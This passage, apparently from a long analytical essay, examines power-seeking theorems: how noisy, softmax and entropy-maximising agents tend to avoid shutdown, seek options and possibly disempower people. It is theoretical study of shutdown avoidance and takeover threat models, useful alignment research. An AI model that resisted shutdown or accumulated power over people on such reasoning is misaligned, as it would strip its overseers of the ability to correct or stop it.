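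The same reasoning extends to copies of larger sets. Applying φᵢ to every utility function in an orbit only reorders the orbit, so Bᵢ has the same average probability as A. If B contains n copies that don't overlap, its average probability is at least n times that of A. When A and B together make up the whole menu, B has an average probability of at least n/(n + 1) at any temperature, which is 99.8% for 500 copies.

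### Which agents the noise affects

Noise makes an agent's chance of survival depend less on its goal. A maximiser always survives under four of the six permutations and always dies under the other two. As the temperature rises, the chance of survival approaches about two thirds under every permutation.

A designer who considers all six permutations equally likely should expect the agent to survive with probability 2/3, whatever the temperature. If the designer knows the agent's utility function, the temperature can greatly change that probability. More noise makes an agent that ranks death last more likely to die, and has the opposite effect on one that ranks death first.

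The second case is worrying if "death" means shutdown. Suppose designers build an agent that gives shutdown a utility of 10 and every other outcome a utility of 0. A maximiser with this utility function always accepts shutdown. If there are two other outcomes, a Boltzmann-rational agent accepts it more than half the time if T is below 10/ln 2, or about 14.4. But if there are 500 other outcomes, the limit falls to 10/ln 500, or about 1.6. With 500 alternatives, the agent avoids shutdown, its preferred outcome, only 2% of the time at T = 1 but 77% of the time at T = 2.

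These failures don't raise the average over the orbit, because the other 500 permutations offset them. Each of those permutations gives the 10 to some other outcome and makes the agent slightly more likely to shut down by accident as T rises. This doesn't help a designer who has got the goal right, because nobody has built the 500 agents that offset the extra risk.

### Every rule based on expected utility

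The proof uses the exponential only to establish that the agent's choice probabilities depend on expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for maximisers and for several other kinds of agent:

- A minimiser picks an option with the lowest expected utility.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options that reach some threshold.
- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
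- A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of the options, ranked by expected utility. Their proof covers the version that treats all options as equally likely to begin with.

The next table shows these rules in the Pac-Man example. The satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3, the best-of-k agent draws two options with replacement, and the quantiliser draws from the top half.

| Rule | Survival if the ghost is worth 10 | If it is worth 5 | If it is worth 0 |
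|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best of two draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Quantiliser | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Random choice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each row averages 2/3, for the same reason that Boltzmann choice does. The minimiser survives in as many permutations as the maximiser, because the worst ending, like the best, is more often a fruit than the ghost. The satisficer meets the theorem's condition more weakly, because survival is more likely than death in two permutations and equally likely in the other four.

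Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general theorem that covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Such a rule doesn't depend on the outcomes' labels, so relabelling the outcomes and utilities together leaves its choices unchanged. Because it produces probabilities, it is at least as likely to choose from a set as from any part of that set. The rest of the proof is the same as for Boltzmann choice.

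The theorem still applies to agents that combine these rules. For example, if an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a satisficer or a Boltzmann-rational agent, its overall choice probabilities still depend only on expected utilities. The theorem also applies if the agent's temperature varies with the stakes, provided that the stakes are measured by the expected utilities of the available options.

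The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the arguments for the exponential form, so doubts about independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) or Gumbel errors aren't a reason to reject it. It also holds for an ε-greedy agent and for one that adds independent, normally distributed errors to its estimates, with the same spread for every option.

### When noise does change the average

The average stays fixed because the options match each other exactly and the rule treats them alike. If either condition fails, changing the temperature can raise or lower the average.

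The earlier menu, with a guaranteed outcome x and two gambles between y and z, doesn't satisfy the copying condition. If x, y and z have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximiser takes one of the gambles in a third of the permutations. A Boltzmann-rational agent at T = 1 takes one with an average probability of 0.38, which approaches 2/3 as T grows. In this example, noise makes the agent more likely to choose from the larger set, the two gambles.

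The nested logit model, which groups similar options together, can have the opposite effect. Suppose the modeller puts the cherry and the apple in one nest and the ghost in another, with a temperature of almost zero inside the fruit nest. The agent then in effect compares the ghost with the better fruit. Swapping the ghost with the cherry would change which options are grouped together, so this agent's choices depend on labels as well as expected utilities. Its average probability of survival is close to 2/3 when the outer temperature is 1, falls to 0.58 when it is 10, and approaches 1/2 as the temperature grows. Noise therefore lowers the average here, but four of the six permutations still make survival more likely at every temperature.

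A default distribution can have a larger effect. In Ortega and Braun's model, the agent starts from default probabilities and is penalized for moving away from them. Suppose its default is to choose the ghost 90% of the time and each fruit 5% of the time. At T = 1, four of the six permutations still make survival more likely than death, and the average probability of survival is 0.63. At T = 5, all six make death more likely, and the average falls to 0.18. As T rises further, the average approaches the default survival probability of 0.10.

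Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result for quantilisers extends to non-uniform starting distributions, as long as no option in A starts out more likely than any option in B. The default in this example fails that condition because it gives the ghost far more weight than either fruit. Noise reduces this agent's tendency to survive because its default favours death. With a uniform default, the same noise would leave the average at 2/3.

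Even an agent that chooses at random survives two thirds of the time in the original example, because it picks an ending and then reaches it without error. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

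## Does noise at every step weaken the pull toward keeping options open?

Whether noise at every step weakens the pull toward keeping options open depends on how the agent values its own later randomness. The theorem covers only a single random draw over outcomes. Softmax policies fall between choosing an outcome at random and choosing every action at random, because their choices are noisy but take account of where each action leads. The plain softmax policy tends to lose its options as its mistakes add up, while the soft-optimal policy can have a stronger tendency to keep them than a maximiser would.

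### The first move

In the Pac-Man example, suppose the player first chooses between turning left, into the ghost, and turning right, where it can then pick the cherry or the apple. The plain softmax policy assumes perfect play after the current step, so it values turning right at the utility of the better fruit. At any temperature, it is therefore more likely to turn right than left in exactly the cases where a maximiser would turn right, which are four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

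The tendency does weaken at high temperatures. The average probability of turning right is almost exactly 2/3 at T = 1 and 0.63 at T = 5. It approaches 1/2 as T grows because the policy chooses between two actions, not among three endings.

With more than two actions, even the count can change. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a position in Montezuma's Revenge where the player has five actions and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. Climbing down is optimal for most reward functions. But if a decision procedure is retargetable over actions and not over their consequences, most of its settings favour one of the other four actions.

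The plain softmax policy can fail in the same way. If survival is worth g more than death, the odds of climbing down are exp(g/T) to 4, so death becomes more likely than survival once T exceeds g/ln 4, or about 0.72g. The one-draw agent's odds depend on the number of endings rather than buttons, and most endings lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

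### A small chance of stopping, many times over

Suppose an agent can shut down or continue at each step, and gets its reward only if it finishes its task. Shutting down is worth the same at any step, and finishing is worth g more. The plain softmax policy then continues with odds of exp(g/T) to 1 at every step. If g is about 4.6T, the agent continues with probability 0.99. Although it prefers to continue at every step, the chance that it is still running is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

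Repetition can also reduce the number of permutations in which the agent is more likely to survive than die. Suppose Pac-Man has to pass the ghost 200 times before reaching the fruit, and could move into the ghost each time. At T = 1, if the ghost is worth 0, Pac-Man survives all 200 meetings 99% of the time. If the ghost is worth 5, he survives each meeting with probability 0.993, but all 200 only 26% of the time. If the ghost is worth 10, he almost never survives. Survival is therefore more likely than death in only two of the six permutations, while a maximiser still survives in four. The number drops from four to two at the 104th meeting.

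This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agent has 200 chances to fall into one particular ending, so swapping that ending's utility with another's no longer swaps their probabilities.

However, a slightly stronger preference can offset this decay, which makes the decay less reassuring. To have an even chance of lasting n steps, the agent needs a gap of only about T(ln n + 0.37), which is about 5T for 100 steps and 14T for a million. If the stakes are high compared with the temperature, this kind of noise won't shut the agent down soon enough to be useful.

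Other noisy agents do very differently on the same task. The table assumes 100 chances to shut down and a gap of 4.6T.

| Agent | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|
| One-draw agent that treats shutdown as a single outcome | 0.99 |
| One-draw agent that lists each shutdown time separately | 0.50 |
| Soft-optimal policy | 0.50 |
| Plain softmax policy | 0.37 |
| Softmax policy that counts its later mistakes as losses | Almost 0 |

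The last agent expects to make a mistake at some point, so continuing seems hardly better than stopping, and it shuts down about half the time on the first step. Expecting mistakes makes them even more likely. Even when the utilities and the temperature are fixed, whether noise weakens the pull toward staying on depends on what the agent believes about its own future behaviour.

### Nine mediocre outcomes

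For the soft-optimal policy, noise can create a pull that the utilities don't justify. Suppose shutting down yields 1, and continuing leads to a choice among nine outcomes worth 0.5 each. A maximiser shuts down. The soft-optimal policy values continuing at 0.5 + T ln 9, so it shuts down with probability

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−0.5/T))

The plain softmax policy compares 1 with 0.5, so the 9 disappears from its formula.

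| Temperature | Soft-optimal policy shuts down | Plain softmax policy shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The soft-optimal policy is more likely to continue than to shut down when T ln 9 exceeds 0.5, which happens when the temperature T is above about 0.23. The plain softmax policy is more likely to shut down at every temperature.

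The effect grows with the number of later choices. In a terminal state such as shutdown, only one action is possible, so the entropy bonus is zero forever. If an agent can always choose among four equally good actions and its discount factor is 0.99, its option premium is T ln 4/(1 − 0.99), or about 139T. To get this agent to accept shutdown, designers would have to make shutdown worth roughly that much more than continued operation.

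To isolate the premium, suppose an agent gets no reward whatever it does, and has four actions that keep it running and a fifth that shuts it down. A maximiser is indifferent between them. The plain softmax policy shuts down a fifth of the time at each step, so its chance of running for 100 steps is about one in five billion. The soft-optimal policy with the same discount factor shuts down about once in 10⁶⁰ steps. Staying on earns it no reward, so it avoids shutdown entirely because of the entropy bonus.

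### Doomed states with many actions

Experiments on robot control show that the entropy bonus can mislead real learning algorithms, though the tasks don't include an off switch. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) begins with an example in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of −1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20.

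Because the actions form a continuous range, the length of an interval replaces the number of options. At T = 1, ignoring a slight discount, the soft value of the good state is 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61, and that of the bad state is −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31. The soft-optimal policy therefore favours the bad state. Soft actor-critic, which approximates this policy, settled in the middle of the wrong half of the range. PPO, a widely used algorithm run without an entropy objective for comparison, learned to go to the good state.

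More training wouldn't help, since the exact solution has the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding intermediate states to any decision process with continuous actions can give the soft-optimal policy any form at a chosen state, even the worst possible, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. The proof uses specially constructed states, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

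Their experiments suggest that the traps also occur in tasks that weren't designed to contain them. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which require precise actions at critical moments. It did better on three other tasks, where the entropy bonus helped it escape mediocre solutions. When the researchers made soft actor-critic use ordinary action values wherever these differed sharply from the soft ones, its control of the vehicle and the quadrotor improved.

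The bad state gets the bonus even though every action there has the same result. The bonus therefore keeps an agent away from shutdown only if shutdown removes actions. If a simulated robot can still "choose" among all its motor commands after its power is cut, being off gets the same bonus as being on.

### Agents that seek only future choice

Several researchers have proposed future choice itself as a goal. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) call their version the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent gets no external reward and maximises the discounted sum of α times the entropy of its actions and β times the entropy of the next state. When β is zero, the agent follows the soft-optimal policy with no reward, and α has no effect on behaviour because there is no other term to weigh it against.

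In one simulation, the agent moved around four rooms with a food source in each, and died if it ran out of energy. It visited the whole arena when food was plentiful, but headed for food with little or no randomness when its energy was low. A second agent was rewarded for eating and given enough ε-greedy noise to match the first agent's survival. It spent most of its time beside one food source. A third agent, which moved at random, died before seeing much of the arena.

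The other simulations showed a similar pattern. A "mouse" lured a "cat" around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. It went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. The researchers also trained a four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. It learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump, because falling over ended the run. So an agent can randomise at every step and still protect itself well, if it narrows its choices when a mistake would be fatal.

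These simulations treat death as a state with no further choices. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this assumption produces the apparent survival instinct. In a physically realistic model, death would break down the boundary between agent and environment and lead to a state of higher entropy, so it should attract an agent that maximises entropy unless the model already separates the agent from its surroundings. The objection is strongest when β is positive. When β is zero, the agent gets no reward for the disorder after death, but the modeller still has to specify that a dead agent has no actions.

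Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in 2013. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) explains that they measured the diversity of the paths open to a system over some time horizon, which they called causal path entropy, and defined a force that pushes the system toward states where this entropy is higher. The force is proportional to a temperature, so raising the temperature strengthens the push toward keeping options open, as it does for the soft-optimal policy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their best-known simulation, in which the force makes a cart keep a pendulum balanced upright, the position from which the pendulum can move in the most ways.

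In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) argued that the theory doesn't explain such behaviour. If time moves in discrete steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the random disturbance is also equally large in every state, each step contributes the same amount wherever the system starts, so the path entropy is the same everywhere and the force is zero. In continuous time, one has to measure entropy relative to a reference process, which Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't specified. The same reasoning applies to the entropy bonus: if every state, including shutdown, offered the same number of actions, an agent with no other reward would have no reason to prefer one state to another.

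Empowerment avoids rewarding actions that make no difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later observes:

Empowerment = max I(A; O) = max [ H(O) − H(O|A) ]

Here A is a sequence of actions, O is a later observation, and the maximum is over the probabilities of the possible sequences. If each sequence fully determines its result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent choosing among nine distinct outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Its empowerment is zero after shutdown and in Zhang and colleagues' bad state, where every action leads to the same place.

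Empowered agents protect themselves, but with a narrower range of behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that their empowered agent alternated between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. In the cart-and-pole task, it kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy-maximising agent swung the pole from side to side.

Seeking control also doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its most useful options. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent can check whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stops working. If the agent doesn't check, the display keeps responding to the machine's buttons. An agent that maximises its long-run average empowerment never checks, because the working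 display gives it one bit of control every other step and the answer about the alarm gives it none.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that power-seeking can come directly from a drive to keep options open, as well as from pursuing some other goal. It extends the warning to an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity. The simulations support the claim about motive but provide little evidence of danger, since the options at stake were mostly harmless. Competition makes the worry more concrete. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program that learned to play the board game Othello by increasing its own available moves and reducing its opponent's.

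### Removing the pull, or redirecting it

A small change to the entropy bonus removes the agent's attraction to states with many actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider measuring entropy relative to a default policy, as Ortega and Braun's model does for a single choice. The default probabilities sum to 1 however many actions a state has, so extra actions give it no advantage. With a uniform default and no reward, the agent moves at random and makes no effort to avoid death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject this version because it defeats the purpose of their theory, but it could help a designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown.

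In the example with nine mediocre outcomes, a uniform default at each step reduces the value of continuing to exactly 0.5. The agent then shuts down 73% of the time at T = 0.5, compared with 23% under the entropy bonus. But if the default probability of shutting down is only 1%, the agent shuts down about 3% of the time at T = 0.5.

Training can also target the preference for running longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. In their grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can step on buttons that postpone the end of the game. The researchers score the agent by comparing its coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so playing longer doesn't in itself raise the score. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and were nearly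 neutral about length. Raising the temperature is much cruder, because it would make an agent careless about the coins as well as about how long it runs.

Other researchers want AI systems to preserve people's options instead of their own. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines a measure of each person's power across the population and over time, and has the AI maximise the total while taking fairness into account. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists following orders and accepting correction among the behaviours that such an objective should encourage. It also lists protecting the AI itself from harm and disempowerment, so even this objective can give an AI a reason to stay switched on.

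## How much do these theorems show about a real agent?

The power-seeking theorems compare each utility function with its own permutations, but a trained AI system has at most one utility function. To predict what such a system will do, we also need to know which goals training tends to produce and what the system would give up for more options.

### From a count to a probability

In the Pac-Man example, a maximiser survives under four of the six ways to assign the utilities. This gives a 2/3 chance of survival only if all six are equally likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this kind of assumption explicit. He asks what we should expect from an expected utility maximiser if we know nothing about its goals, and represents this ignorance by a probability distribution that stays the same when we swap utilities between outcomes. The counts in the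 theorems then become probabilities. If set B contains n copies of set A, the agent is at least n times as likely to prefer B as to prefer A.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems get their goals at random, and their goals aren't random if designers have any influence over training. Suppose designers want an agent to accept shutdown, and there are 500 other outcomes. Training gives the agent the intended goal with probability q, and otherwise a goal picked at random from the orbit. A maximiser then avoids shutdown with probability (1 − q) × 500/501. The theorem concerns the second factor, which is almost 1. The first factor depends on how reliable the training is, which we can't learn by counting permutations.

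Training may also favour some goals without anyone intending it. For example, if each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, a goal that is nine bits shorter than its rivals is 512 times as likely as any one of them, and so more likely than 500 of them combined. People also tend to write reward functions that depend on a few features of the world, and most permutations of such a function are arbitrary lists of numbers that nobody would write down. Turner acknowledges that his results don't account for how people express reward functions in practice.

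Turner and Tadepalli partly address this with a more structured version of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent is rewarded for the items it holds at the end, with a fixed reward for each of four kinds of item, and they permute only these four rewards. Suppose a learning algorithm can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If it learns to stay in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their rewards makes it leave. But this guarantees only that at least as many permutations make it leave as make it stay, whereas the guaranteed ratio was very large when Turner and Tadepalli permuted the rewards of whole screens.

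Thorstad considers a reading that doesn't require random goals, on which an agent that accepts shutdown was lucky because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the permuted goals. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and a state in a room to its right at 1, and swapping the two values makes it go right. But a swap that is simple to write down could be a large change for a training process. Participants in an online discussion with Elstner made the related point that the theorems describe selection from an ensemble of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will probably seek power.

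The count is most relevant when training goes wrong. If the designers miss their target and produce a goal that has little to do with shutdown, the great majority of such goals lead to an agent that avoids shutdown. Turner argues along these lines that designers are more likely to have got a goal wrong when there are more ways to get it wrong. Even with q = 0.99, the agent in the example avoids shutdown about 1% of the time, which could be too often for a very capable system.

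### Ending up with options and paying for them

The theorems count a permutation in favour of survival whenever survival is more likely than death, so a probability of 0.501 counts as much as 0.999. They also ignore ties. If an agent always tosses a fair coin between A and B, both counts are zero, and the inequality holds in both directions for every n because zero is at least n times zero.

An agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random survives 2/3 of the time, just as the average maximiser does, so comparing average probabilities can't distinguish them. To do that, we have to see what each would sacrifice for a better position. Tarsney describes an agent that can accept its current position or risk a bad outcome for a chance at a more powerful one. If the current position is worth 5, the more powerful one 10 and the bad outcome 0, a maximiser takes the risk when the chance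 of failure is below 50%.

| Agent | Takes the risk if failure has a 10% chance | If failure has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 98% | 2% |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 100 | 51% | 49% |
| Random chooser | 50% | 50% |

The last two agents hardly respond to how likely they are to succeed. If most of the available endings require staying alive, they will usually stay alive, but it seems misleading to call this power-seeking. They could still be harmful, because an agent that picks a plan at random and carries it out competently can do as much damage as one that chose the same plan for a reason.

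### More options, but no copies

The theorems also require more than a larger set of options. If we write each lottery as the probabilities of three outcomes x, y and z, the earlier example of a sure outcome against two gambles becomes

A = {(1, 0, 0)}, B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}

This is Turner's own counterexample to the idea that counting options is enough. When the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser chooses from A under four of the six permutations, even though B has twice as many members. If we change the 9 to a 5, the maximiser chooses from B under four permutations instead, because the better gamble is worth 7 when x is worth 5. If we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly from an interval, it chooses from B about 57% of the time.

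Here B contains no copy of A, so a utility function that favours A needn't have a partner that favours B. But even when B contains a copy of A and a further option, a maximiser may be no more likely to choose B than A. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones. A maximiser goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it has the opposite preference, so the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

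Noise breaks this tie because the agent sometimes chooses the extra lottery by mistake. Suppose the first two outcomes are worth 6 and 0 in either order. At T = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent that chooses among the three lotteries goes down 33% of the time in one order and 91% in the other, for an average of 62%.

Turner and colleagues' theorem about single actions has another demanding condition. No action other than the two being compared may lead to the states beyond them. This condition fails if the agent can step aside and then come back, because it can still reach all of those states. The theorem therefore applies much better to irreversible choices than to everyday ones.

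### Majorities that run in a circle

Even if most permutations favour a over b, and most favour b over c, it doesn't follow that most favour a over c. A counterexample from an online discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's paper is a procedure with three options and a parameter that can take three values. The table gives the weight of each option, and dividing by 6 turns the weights into probabilities.

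| Option | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option a beats b for two of the three parameter values, b beats c for two, and c beats a for two. The same pattern in voting is called Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority prefers each candidate to the next in a circle.

Boltzmann-rational agents can also produce such a cycle. One example has three gambles over x, y and z with probabilities (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), where the utilities of x, y and z are 10, 9 and 0 in some order.

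| Utilities of x, y, z | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 10, 0, 9 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 9, 10, 0 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 0, 10, 9 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 9, 0, 10 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 8.4 |

Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2 in four rows, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in four, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in four. The Boltzmann rule always gives the better of two options the higher probability, so the cycle exists at every temperature.

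The fix proposed in the same discussion is to add up each option's probabilities over the whole orbit and compare the totals. The totals are ordinary numbers, so ranking options by them can't produce a cycle. In this example, all three gambles have the same total, which seems right.

The repair requires a slightly stronger form of retargetability. Whenever A is more likely than B by some margin, the permuted parameter must make B more likely than A by at least that margin. Boltzmann choice satisfies this whenever the original theorem applies, because the chain of inequalities in the proof also shows that the margin doesn't shrink. The three gambles don't meet the theorem's conditions, because swapping two outcomes never turns one gamble into another. So the objection is a reason not to use the "most permutations" relation as a general way to rank options, but it doesn't affect the result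 about Boltzmann-rational agents.

### What counts as one outcome?

A Boltzmann-rational agent's chance of survival depends on how many ways to die we list, which is the same problem as with the buses and paraphrases. Pac-Man has four ghosts, so we could list death once or list being eaten by each ghost as a separate ending. Suppose every death is worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0. A maximiser takes the cherry in both cases. At T = 5, a Boltzmann-rational agent survives 76% of the time if we list death once, but only 44% of the time if we list it four times.

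The orbit also changes, because there are now six endings and four of them are deaths. The set of deaths contains two copies of the set of fruits, so the theorem now implies that at least twice as many permutations favour death as favour survival. This change in the orbit affects maximisers too, although no particular maximiser behaves differently.

Thorstad builds an objection on this by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, which would mean that designers could make agents harmless just by giving them a Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, we can't conclude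 much from the fact that shutdown is a single state either.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires that the decision procedure can accept the permuted parameters. If no training process would produce an agent that cares which sheep it counts, most permutations of the dream states aren't available, and the size of Dreamland doesn't matter. But then we would have to find out which differences training can make an agent care about before we could count anything.

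Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* for distinguishing outcomes finely. He calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could lead to the same outcome, and "grand world" if the outcomes include enough detail to prevent this. Suppose an agent wants to calculate digits of π and could pause to repurpose the atoms of humanity. It might dislike the pause itself, and a list of outcomes that omits how the agent reached them would rule out this preference in advance. If outcomes include the route, a one-draw agent treats each path to an outcome as a separate option, which brings it closer to the soft-optimal policy described earlier.

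### Predicting an agent without knowing its goal

Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, to do. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well, that our uncertainty is symmetric around this expectation, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the others. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. So if she has only two acts to choose from, we can't predict which she will take.

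With three or more acts, he finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. If our uncertainty about Sia's desires follows a normal distribution, the spread in our estimate of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin flip. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. For example, if she chooses between one certain outcome and two coin flips, with no outcomes in common, she takes the certain one about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. Noise would weaken this already small bias, since each act's probability approaches one third as the temperature grows.

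The bias toward leaving less to chance need not favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia is a highly disruptive agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. He also finds that she is biased toward keeping her current desires and toward acts that allow more choices later, but he distinguishes this last bias from a bias toward survival, resources or power. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias toward keeping current desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

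Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and gives four definitions of a "wider" range. The table shows how a maximiser with unknown goals chooses between two positions, I and J, under each definition.

| I gives more power than J if I's lotteries | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| include all of J's and some others | I is more likely |
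| extend beyond J's in every direction | I is almost certain |
| include a relabelled copy of J's and some others | I is at least as likely |
| extend beyond a relabelled copy of J's in every direction | I is more likely |

The first two definitions give some support to the usual examples of useful means. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it can usually get whatever lottery its destruction would have produced, as well as others. With a plain softmax policy, the near certainty in the second row would weaken to "more likely", because the policy gives some probability to both positions.

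Most real choices close off some options while opening others, so the first two definitions rarely rank them. The two that allow relabelling apply more widely but still leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to do. For three outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

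An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets 1 from the first position and 0.8 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. So an agent satisfied by most outcomes prefers the first position, because it can prevent the worst outcome there, while an agent satisfied by only one prefers the second, where it has more power to bring that outcome about. We have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

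The incompleteness matters less if an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most expected utility maximisers to be tempted by such power, unless they already expect a very good outcome or seeking power has very large downsides. In a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, he thinks the theory may be of little use for predicting what AI agents will do. This conditional conclusion seems right, and it means that much of the disagreement is about what opportunities AI agents will have rather than about the theorems.

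### From keeping options open to disempowering people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues informally that certain means, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The theorems avoid this difficulty by comparing choice probabilities directly, but they still face another, which Thorstad emphasises.

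Even if agents pursue power, they may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without necessarily destroying their competitors, though they consider it an open question how strong such arguments are.

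Thorstad also objects that an agent's avoiding shutdown affects whether people could stop it from disempowering them, but doesn't show that it would try to. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

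Turner has sketched how copies might bridge this gap. An agent that controls the world can bring about more combinations of features than one that has to share control. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features and other people fix two of them. The agent can then bring about 256 combinations, compared with 1,024 if it controlled all ten. The 768 extra combinations contain three copies of the original 256, because we can flip either of the two fixed features or both. At least three times as many permutations therefore favour taking control as favour sharing it. This makes the step from survival to control more plausible, but the calculation assumes that the agent loses nothing by taking control and that any combination of features could have any value under its goal.

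An agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would each give way to anyone who suggested different ones, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power means disempowering others when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens.

### Can training be retargeted?

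Developers shape a neural network's behaviour by rewarding it during training, rather than by writing a utility function into it. Turner and Tadepalli warn that a capable network may not be best understood as trying to get reward, because reward updates the network without guaranteeing that it will pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since said that the original paper on optimal policies strongly makes the mistake of treating trained networks this way, and that the later paper does so less. He considers optimal policies a red herring for alignment and the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose according to outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision would lead to.

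The argument can be applied to training without assuming that the trained network has a utility function. Let f(X | u) be the probability that training with reward function u produces a policy that ends up in set X. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and each relabelling φᵢ satisfies

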